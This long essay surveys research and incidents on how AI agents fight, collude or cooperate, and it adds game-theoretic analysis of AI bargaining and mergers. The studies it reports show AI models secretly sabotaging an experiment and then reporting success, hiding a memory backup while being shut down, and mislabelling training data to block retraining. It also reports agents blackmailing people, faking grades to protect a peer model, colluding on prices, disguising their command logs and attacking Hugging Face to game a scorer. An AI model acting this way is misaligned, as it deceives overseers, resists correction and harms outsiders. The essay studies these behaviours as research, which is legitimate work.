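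In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, locking the others out, and agreed to a truce only after reversing the lockout. Anthropic says that models of this class often did this. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the software unusable.

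These reversals are encouraging because an agent that had already subdued its rivals gave up its control. But the rivals regained access only because that agent reversed its decision.

### What the copies were fighting for

The three agents were probably not fighting over lasting goals. They were copies of one model, so they would have shared any goal that training had given them. They disagreed only about the programming language, and that came from their instructions. (A goal that refers to the agent itself, such as completing its own assignments, would be an exception, since each copy would then want something different.)

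The way some conflicts ended supports the same conclusion. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a tournament to see which programming language gave the best performance. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The other two conceded and gave up what their users had asked for, although nobody could have forced them to. As with the lottery over the off switch, an agent whose final goal was a TypeScript version would have gone back to sabotage as soon as it lost.

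Some agents also made peace once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, apologised in writing and asked for a human to step in. The paperclip AI might use the same knowledge to predict its rivals' next moves, but it wouldn't see it as a reason to stop, because a staple AI uses just as much steel whether or not it is hostile.

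The best explanation for why the fights began therefore seems to be that the agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks. A story about facing opponents may also have contributed, since the agents assumed their opponents were deliberate before they had much evidence.

Anthropic suspects that agents settle such conflicts when they consider what the others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this. Anthropic also sees an unresolved tension between wanting agents to work unsupervised and wanting them to stop and ask when their instructions are ambiguous. It thinks more capable models won't automatically be more peaceful, because they can also use force more quickly.

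The result would be easier to interpret with several comparisons that Anthropic doesn't report. In one, a faulty program, rather than another agent, would keep undoing the work. If the agents attacked the program just as hard, that would suggest they were removing an obstacle regardless of whether it was a rival. In others, the agents would know about each other from the start, or have instructions about what to do if their orders conflicted.

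The experiment also didn't mix different models. Copies tend to make the same choices, so if one is inclined to escalate, the other two probably are as well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their part of a project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. Three different models might fight either less or more than three copies of one model.

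Agents can also do each other a lot of harm without any hostility, just by trying to get their own work done. Anthropic asked a group of them to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents interfered with each other by flooding the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

### A threat of replacement

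In June 2025, Anthropic had tested how models act when threatened with replacement, a threat the agents in the turf war did not face. For this study of what it called agentic misalignment, the researchers placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, where the models could send emails and take other actions on their own. Some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and some allowed a fictional executive to die.

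DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025) reports that in the study, either a conflict of goals or a threat to the model's continued operation, such as a plan to replace it, could trigger the harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved ethically, so the harmful behaviour was a reaction to these pressures.

The standard argument does not fully explain the effect of replacement. If the paperclip AI would make 1,000 paperclips next year and a successor with the same goal would make 1,500, the AI should welcome being replaced, because more paperclips would be made. A model that resists replacement when its goal is not at stake may doubt that its successor would do the job as well. It may also want to keep running regardless of its goal, or be imitating stories about machines that fight to survive.

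TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) points out that the researchers deliberately built situations with no easy ethical way out. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model will ever cause harm, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary work. It also makes the situation resemble a thriller in which a cornered character does something desperate, and that story is easy for a model to find. To estimate the danger in practice, we would need to test the same threat in an ordinary office where an honest complaint had a good chance of working.

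### What the 2026 update changes

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the study a year later in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But they caution that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal signals it uses to represent being in a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

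Most of Lynch and colleagues' new cases involve a moral objection rather than a threat to the model. In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove part of what another model represents about itself. The AI agent working on the project has objected, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it may post. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those 19, it did so secretly, for example by making the experiment ineffective and then reporting that it had gone well. In the main example they describe, it reasoned that the team would probably restart the run if it cancelled it openly.

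Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, paused or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. The models that interfered openly also put their own judgement above that of the people in charge, but those people could see what had happened and reverse it.

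Gemini's task was to run the experiment, so it can't have sabotaged it to finish an assigned task. It might have acted on a lasting goal, if it cares about how companies treat AI models. But the scenario also gave Gemini a role, because the project messages it read included earlier objections under its own name and a reply from a project leader who had lost patience. Running the scenario without these messages would show whether Gemini would object anyway or was only continuing that role. Gemini also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion seems to have made little difference, though the numbers are small.

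Another case comes closer to what Omohundro predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as an agent with broad permissions and instructions to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, it first backed itself up by publishing a copy of its memory files. The operator told it to remove the copy, and it removed the visible one but secretly made another. This went against its instructions, and nobody had told it to win anything, so the remaining explanations are that it had a lasting goal of staying in existence or that it was acting out a very familiar story. Lynch and colleagues describe this case but don't say how often it happens.

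The scenario is based on a real incident. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing his decision. But we can't tell from a single incident, with nothing to compare it to, whether the agent was trying to finish its task or imitating the angry posts that people write about each other online.

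### Changing a label to change the next model

The clearest evidence that current models act on something beyond their instructions comes from another experiment in the same work. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help run a system for surveilling citizens. The judge only had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

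The three versions differed in one sentence, about what would happen to the labels. In the standard version, the company would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, so an honest answer would help remove the refusals. In the reversed version, it would train future models against the behaviour labelled "compliant". The neutral version omitted the sentence.

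| Judge | Wrong labels, standard version | Neutral version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |

Each figure comes from 90 judgements. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so the stated consequences must have caused the difference. When Lynch and colleagues also let the judges decline to answer, most did. But in the standard version, Opus 4.8 still misled the company with a wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases, even though it could easily have avoided helping by declining.

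This looks like the kind of goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom expected, since the judges tried to keep training from changing how models behave. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described those models as future versions of itself. The judges didn't attack anyone, but they tried to stop their developer from doing what it said it would do. Models from other companies did this much less. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1 per cent of cases in the standard version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 per cent. Lynch and colleagues warn that this gap may not reflect a real difference between companies, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold.

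The experiment doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the judge is responding to a story. The sentence about training also turns the transcript into a tale of a good AI whose makers want to break its will, and a judge might side with that AI. Two changes could test this: describing the same consequence in duller terms, or using a trait that the model prefers but that nobody would write a story about.

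Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them while testing particular models, so their rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in real use. Their samples are also small. By the method they use, zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

### Fighting over scarce resources

AI agents learned to disable their competitors long before they could explain their actions in words. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained two simple agents in a small game in which each earned points by collecting apples. An agent could also fire a beam at the other to remove it from the game for a while, though this earned no points directly. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to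 fire much more often when apples were scarce.

These agents weren't trained on stories, so an AI doesn't need human examples to discover that disabling a competitor can help it. But they learned this over many rounds of a game that rewarded only collecting apples. They were doing what their training rewarded, and the agents they disabled soon returned to the game.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for similar behaviour in language models. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that search a grid for food. Each agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can move, stay put, reproduce, give energy to others, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers told the agents these rules but gave them no goal, not even staying alive.

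In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so each agent could survive about 20 steps, or roughly twice that if it immediately killed the other.

| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, after one sentence calling it a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
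| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models, gave energy to the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

The researchers interpret GPT-4o's attacks as evidence of a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked much less after reading that it was a player in a simulation game. If it had been playing to win, they argue, the added sentence shouldn't have reduced its attacks. But all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur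 about 8 per cent of the time. The sentence might also have suggested a different story, about players who treat each other fairly.

The instructions gave the agents an obvious hint by stating that an agent could "attack and kill other agents". The reply form at every step also had a line for the name of the agent to attack, or "none". Masumori and Ikegami found similar tendencies with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, but they don't report a version in which the agents had to think of attacking for themselves.

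A second experiment tested whether agents would put survival ahead of a task. Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to collect a treasure within 20 steps, and in one version warned it that the only path led through poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the path was safe. When the path was poisoned, GPT-4o and three other models went for it in only a third of the trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went through the poison.

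Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as a survival instinct. If they are right, it differs from the one that instrumental convergence predicts. An agent that wanted only the treasure would walk through the poison if it could reach the treasure before dying, because surviving without it would be worth nothing to the agent. The models that went ahead therefore behaved more like the agent in the theory than those that refused.

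Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up these habits from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. This is close to the story explanation, and it would fit the fact that agents with no goal to protect still fought for a few more steps. A useful comparison would keep all the numbers but replace "energy" and "death" with neutral words, so that an agent at zero stopped receiving messages.

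### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as a test of whether an agent can stay coherent and profitable over a very long time. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs tells each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

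The models soon treated their competitors as obstacles or tools. Futurism reports that in an early contest, Claude Opus 4.6 joined a price cartel and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later Claude model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the earlier table of responses, this would count as subduing a rival while still profiting from it.

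Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that mostly declined to cheat, though apparently from fear of the consequences. It turned down a price agreement because that seemed "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have built into the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had said that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If Andon Labs is right about the motive, Opus 4.8 might behave worse where it saw no risk of getting caught.

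In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending business. TechFeed says that they knew their competitors were AIs but not which ones, since they wrote to each other under human names. They agreed to truces in their price wars but often broke them. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. Despite breaking the most truces, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, compared with about $7,400 for Sol and $3,200 for Kimi, according to TechFeed.

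These broken truces resemble the commitment problem from the previous section. A model that keeps its prices up loses customers as soon as another model lowers its own, and nobody enforces the agreement. The contest also ends after a year, so a reputation for keeping promises loses value as the end approaches. Andon Labs could test how much this deadline matters by not telling the models when the contest will end.

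The obvious explanation is that the models were playing a game they had been told to win. The instructions reward only money, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may regard cheating there much as people regard bluffing in poker. This wouldn't excuse the behavior if companies gave agents similar instructions in real markets. But it means the contests can't show that a model wants power over its competitors for its own purposes. To test that, Andon Labs would have to run the same market with no ranking and with instructions to run a decent business, and see whether the models still tried to control each other.

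### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could do this with a modified version of Anthropic's turf war. They would give an agent a task, let another agent get in its way, and then change one thing at a time. For each explanation, the table shows what we would expect if it alone were correct.

| Change | Lasting goal | Assigned task | Game to win | Familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
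| The operator cancels the task during the conflict | Sabotage continues, perhaps secretly | Stops | Stops | May continue |
| The other agent would achieve the same result just as well | Stops | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| The instructions say that beating the other agent earns nothing | Continues | Continues | Stops | May continue |
| Neutral words replace all talk of rivals, attacks and shutdown | Continues | Continues | Continues | Mostly stops |

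Cancelling the task would be the most informative change for the argument about takeover. An agent that stops when its operator tells it to is much less dangerous than one that keeps fighting, however ruthless it was before. But the agent would have to believe the message, and agents in the turf war were so quick to suspect their opponents that they might take a cancellation for an opponent's trick. The researchers could send the message through a channel that only the operator can use, and check beforehand that the agent trusts that channel.

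Experiments would also have to account for agents that recognise they are being tested. Excluding the runs in which an agent mentions a test is not enough, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can notice the test without mentioning it. Suppressing the agent's internal signals that it is being tested, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a better check. The agent's written reasoning would help less, because it doesn't always reflect what caused the agent's behaviour.

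The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. Suppose the agent committed sabotage in 10 of 20 runs when the task was still active and in 4 of 20 when the operator had cancelled it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 120 runs of each version, as in Anthropic's experiment, a fall from 60 to 24 would leave almost no doubt that cancelling the task made a difference.

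## When AIs would cooperate or merge

Two AIs that want different things could go to war for the same reasons as two states. They may disagree about who would win, be unable to divide what they both want, or have no reason to trust each other's promises. But AIs may have ways to avoid war that people lack. A president can't let a rival read her mind or guarantee what her successor will do. An AI is software, so a rival might be able to inspect it, or run a copy of it to see how it behaves. If an AI can also change its own goal, it can make itself want to keep a promise, even when breaking it would better serve its original goal.

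### Merging instead of fighting

Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of all resources. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, so each can expect 0.4 from fighting. They could instead build a joint successor that maximises

0.5P + 0.5S,

where P and S measure how far the two goals are achieved, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as they would be with all the resources). If the successor spends half of the resources on each goal, each AI gets 0.5, which is a quarter more than it can expect from a war.

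The formula doesn't quite guarantee that result. If both goals are proportional to resources, P and S add up to 1 however the successor divides the resources, so it would be as willing to make only paperclips as to divide them evenly. The AIs would have to specify an even division or a fair coin toss. If each extra tonne of steel adds less to a goal than the one before, the formula already favours an even division.

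A merger can also give both AIs more than they would get by splitting each resource equally. Suppose the northern mines are worth 0.7 to the paperclip AI and 0.3 to the staple AI, and the reverse is true of the southern mines. If each AI took half of each region, both would get 0.5. The joint successor would use the north for paperclips and the south for staples, and both AIs would get 0.7.

The greatest advantage of merging may be that the weights on the two goals stay fixed when power shifts. In the earlier case, the paperclip AI's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Both AIs would have preferred a deal worth 1.6 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 to the staple AI, but the staple AI had no reason to honour it later. A joint successor that spent 80 per cent of the resources on paperclips in both periods would deliver that deal, and there would be no separate staple AI in the second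 period to break it.

The merger itself would still be risky for whichever AI went first. If the paperclip AI rewrites its goal first, it starts working partly for staples while its rival still works only for staples. The AIs could reduce this risk by building the successor together and handing over their resources in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway.

### Why the weights may have to change

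One reason for the successor to maximise a weighted sum is that every efficient agreement can take this form if the two AIs have the same beliefs. An agreement is efficient if no other available plan would give one AI more without giving the other less.

Each plan for the successor gives the two AIs a pair of expected results, which we can plot as a point on a graph. The successor can also choose between two plans by tossing a biased coin, so every point on the straight line between the plans' points is available too. The available points therefore form a shape without dents. Efficient points lie on the shape's outer edge, and we can draw a straight line through any of them that leaves the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights, and no available point has a higher weighted sum than the efficient one. In the example with the mines, any paperclip weight between 0.3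 and 0.7 leads to the same division, so the AIs may not need to agree on an exact number.

In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch found that when the parties disagree about the facts, an efficient agreement can't generally keep their weights fixed. The successor has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the successor later observes. Its priorities therefore shift over time towards the party that predicted better.

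Suppose the paperclip AI thinks a new reactor has a 90 per cent chance of passing its test, while the staple AI puts the chance at 10 per cent. Assume the total resources are the same either way. The two goals start with equal weights, so if the reactor passes, the weights become 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for staples. If both goals are proportional to resources, the successor then makes only paperclips. If the reactor fails, it makes only staples. Before the test, each AI expects its goal to get 0.9 of the resources, compared with 0.5 under fixed weights, so both prefer this deal. The deal is in effect a bet, and the AI that loses will want to back out.

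A bet could even prevent a war that would otherwise start because each side expects to win. In the earlier example, an AI thought it had a 0.8 chance of winning and its opponents thought it had a 0.4 chance, so no fixed division satisfied both sides. If two AIs with those beliefs simulated the war and gave everything to the simulated winner, they would expect shares of 0.8 and 0.6, which is more than either could expect from fighting. This would require both to accept the simulation as accurate and the loser to be unable to start a real war afterwards.

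### Promises that a rival can read

Both the merger and the bet depend on promises that the AIs can't break. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows how readable code could make such promises possible. In his model, each player submits a program to play the game on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing. Suppose both AIs submit the same program, which keeps the peace if the other side's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both AIs then get 3,000. If the staple AI submitted any other program, the paperclip AI's program would attack, and the staple AI would get at most 1,000. Neither AI can gain by switching programs, so peace is stable in a game where it otherwise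 wouldn't be.

Checking whether two AIs' code is identical is a fragile test for cooperation, because a single extra space would lead them to fight. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs with different code can also cooperate, by proving mathematically how the other will behave. But if both AIs always attack, neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so being able to read each other's code does not guarantee peace, though it makes it possible.

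Each AI must also know that the code it reads is the code the other will run. The staple AI could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one, or keep a hostile copy somewhere else. Even honest disclosure might not help much with today's language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. A rival could test a copy instead, but the copy might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

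### Fair weights and the race to commit

If the AIs solve all of this, they still have to choose the weights. They can't count one paperclip as equal to one staple. In the earlier example, the same machine could make 1,000 paperclips or 3,000 staples, so a successor that weighted them equally would make only staples.

Measuring each goal from 0 to 1 avoids that, but it doesn't determine which division is fair. If the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would again destroy a fifth of the resources, it can expect 0.48 from fighting and its rival can expect 0.32. The paperclip AI could get 0.5 under an equal division, 0.58 if both gained equally compared with war, or 0.6 if shares matched their chances of winning. Both AIs prefer all three divisions to war, but each has a reason to insist on a different one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different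 notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs among the challenges for cooperation.

An AI that can bind itself can also use this to demand more. In the earlier example, the two equal AIs each expect 0.4 from war. If the paperclip AI irrevocably commits to fight for anything less than 0.59, the staple AI does better to accept 0.41. But the staple AI could make the same commitment, and if both commit before they hear from each other, they fight. If both hold back, they get 0.5 each. With these numbers, an AI does better to commit unless it thinks its rival is more than 90 per cent likely to commit. If each commits with a probability of exactly 90 per cent, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they go to war 81 per cent of the time.

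War is less likely if the AIs demand less. With a demand of 0.55 instead of 0.59, the same reasoning gives each AI a 50 per cent probability of committing and a 25 per cent chance of war.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a richer version of this problem. Before bargaining starts, each AI can commit to some or all of the rules it will follow, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities. Bargaining begins once both AIs know the rules each has committed to. It fails if those rules lock in incompatible demands, for example if one AI insists on 50 per cent and the other on 70.

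The commitments can be conditional, so the AIs don't have to choose between a rigid demand and giving in to whoever commits first. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. An AI could also commit early to a general principle, such as treating both sides symmetrically, and settle the details when it knows more.

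An AI might even refuse to listen to its rival. Suppose the paperclip AI wants to use a careful conditional program but can't yet prove that it will. The staple AI might use the delay to commit to a high demand, hoping the paperclip AI will adapt to it. If the paperclip AI visibly stops listening, the staple AI gains less by committing first. This is dangerous, because the staple AI may stop listening for the same reason.

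Tennenholtz asked which pairs of programs would be stable. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs will arrive at a stable pair, because each may be wrong about what the other will commit to. Two intelligent AIs could therefore fight even though both would have accepted an equal division. In the model, however, every commitment is fully credible, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI isn't really running the code it claims to run. It also leaves out the AIs' developers, who could make a fight less likely by giving their systems the same rule for dividing things.

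A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggests a way for AIs to limit the damage from a clash. Each AI could commit to destroying some of what the other takes beyond its fair share, and a little more for whatever it loses itself. In the commenter's example, two AIs that each insist on 51 per cent end up with 47 per cent each, which is wasteful but much better than a war.

### Copies of the same AI

Two AIs with exactly the same goal would not need this bargaining. If both want as many paperclips in the world as possible, it makes no difference to either which one makes them.

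The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game show how strong this effect is if each AI cares about the total. The total is 6,000 if neither AI attacks, 5,000 if one does and 2,000 if both do. Each AI should therefore keep the peace whatever the other does. If one attacked by mistake, the other should let itself be destroyed, because attacking back would reduce the total from 5,000 to 2,000.

Copies of an AI still conflict when their goals refer to the agent itself, such as "finish my task" or "make sure I survive". If two copies each want to survive but their computer has room for only one, they are rivals just as two unrelated AIs would be.

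Copies also tend to make the same choices. This ruined their scores in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it could help them agree on terms, because a division that seems fair to one will probably seem fair to the others.

### Collusion on prices

AI agents can already reach some agreements without being able to read each other's code or enforce what they agree. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this position can be expected to undercut each other until hardly any profit is left.

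The agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

A made-up example shows why selfish agents might do this. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 and sell it for 14 to a total of 100 customers. Each sells 25 items and earns 100 per round. One of them could cut its price to 13.99 and earn 399 in one round by taking every customer, but the others would see the cut, and the price war that followed could wipe out all profit from then on. A seller that expects four or more rounds therefore earns more by keeping its price at 14.

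Agreements like this one last only while each agent expects to gain from the next round, so they would do little to restrain an AI that could eliminate its competitors in a single round. They can fail even when competitors meet again, as the broken truces in the vending-machine contest showed.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

AIs sometimes help each other even when offered nothing in return. For *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song and her colleagues tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They found that all eight went against their users' wishes in order to protect another model. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, or copied the other model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to another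 location.

In some cases, a model had to grade another model's work. Fortune (2026) reports that the grading model would pretend to grade accurately when it thought humans were watching, and otherwise falsify the scores or secretly save the other model's weights. Song told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting another model. The models learned about the planned shutdown from documents they read while working on other tasks.

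These models weren't bargaining, and no rival was threatening them. In a second article in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may have picked up the behaviour from human writing about protecting others. They also consider a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether a model also resists a plan to dismiss a human employee. It should resist if it learned from human writing to protect others or if it dislikes harming any agent, but not if it feels solidarity only with AIs.

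Whatever the reason, an AI that won't let humans delete another AI might also be unwilling to destroy one itself, which would make war between AIs less likely. But humans who use one model to check another would have less reason to rely on the checking model's reports.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. This was impossible in perhaps a third of the tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

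Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents mainly hoped to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

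The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. They made rules for shared files that let an agent ask the rest to hold off and let any agent veto a change. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by 13 July.

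The signatures could show who had sent a message, but not whether the sender would keep its promises. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Some agents also found a way to run one command while their own records showed another, and about 7 per cent of the records contained such fakes. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they illustrate why an AI might not trust a rival's offer to show what it is running.

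Very little of the cooperation resembled bargaining between rivals. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, such as two agents agreeing to watch over each other's files, and they didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had its own task, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. (An AI did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.)

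The agents may also have been following orders. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more deferential to other agents. But Anderson also describes similar behavior by another company's model. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs that were meant to be separate.

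The incident shows that many similar agents can work together against their developer's wishes. It is much weaker evidence about AIs with opposing goals, because a paperclip AI and a staple AI wouldn't both gain from the same trick.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. An agent had to crash its own target to find out whether it would restart in an easier version, and couldn't restore the original. Other agents left scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and shut down, when they could no longer benefit from the findings.

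METR documented these cases in its August report, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* brought them to a wider audience in November 2026. The article reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to pressure. They may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing. Or developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded the group's result.

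The details suggest that the sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Many of the volunteers had already seen an answer by cheating and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, and other agents urged it to go ahead. It then reasoned that its prospects might already be "near zero", so giving them up was rational.

Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment would end that chance but has a 10 per cent chance of letting 300 others pass. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse. But the experiment would let 30 others pass on average, so the agent should accept if it values another agent's success at more than one six-hundredth of its own. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts seems to have made a similar calculation with a different result. It still hoped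 to pass, decided its own script was too risky because of what it might reveal, and deleted it minutes before submitting.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never checked how an agent had found its answer, so any of the volunteers could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. They gave up much more than they thought, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how much they would knowingly sacrifice.

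We would learn more from agents that knew they had a good chance of success. If they still volunteered without pressure from other agents, their behaviour would be much harder to explain as obedience or as a favour that required little sacrifice.

### What peace among AIs means for everyone else

An agreement between AIs can benefit all of them while harming others. The agents in the pricing game avoided a price war at their customers' expense. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' rules protected one another's work much better than they protected outsiders. One agent that had gained access to a cloud computing service noted that the board hadn't forbidden using it, and took this as permission to explore. The rules did sometimes restrain the agents. One considered emailing a researcher for access to private data but asked the others for consent first, and ethical objections stopped the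 plan.

Agents can also neglect outsiders because each does only part of the job. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, which compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 simulated tasks. The teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in all 12. When a bank asked how to earn more from new loans, a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, while a team designed a plan aimed at people in low-income areas. When agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two older models, so developers may be able to reduce it.

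The merged successor of the paperclip AI and the staple AI gives no weight to people, and humans might have been safer if the two AIs had remained enemies. Suppose defeating humanity is worth 1 to the paperclip AI and peace with humans is worth 0.25. If it would have a 30 per cent chance of winning alone, and fighting would lose it 0.1 whatever the outcome, attacking is worth only 0.2, so it keeps the peace. If it joins forces with the staple AI, their chance of winning might rise to 80 per cent. Even if it gets only half of what they win and loses 0.05 by fighting, attacking is now worth 0.35.

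Humans also lose their value as allies when the AIs merge. If the two AIs were about to fight and human help would raise either one's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, that help would be worth up to 0.16 of all resources to each AI, since the winner gets 0.8. Once the AIs have merged, they no longer need help winning a war, so they have no reason to give humans resources in exchange for it.

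Two AIs might include humans in the deal if humans could still do enough damage or provide something the AIs needed. But humans have no code for the AIs to inspect, so they can't make the kind of promise that lets AIs trust each other. Humans might do better to influence the terms beforehand, while they still train the AIs and decide their goals.

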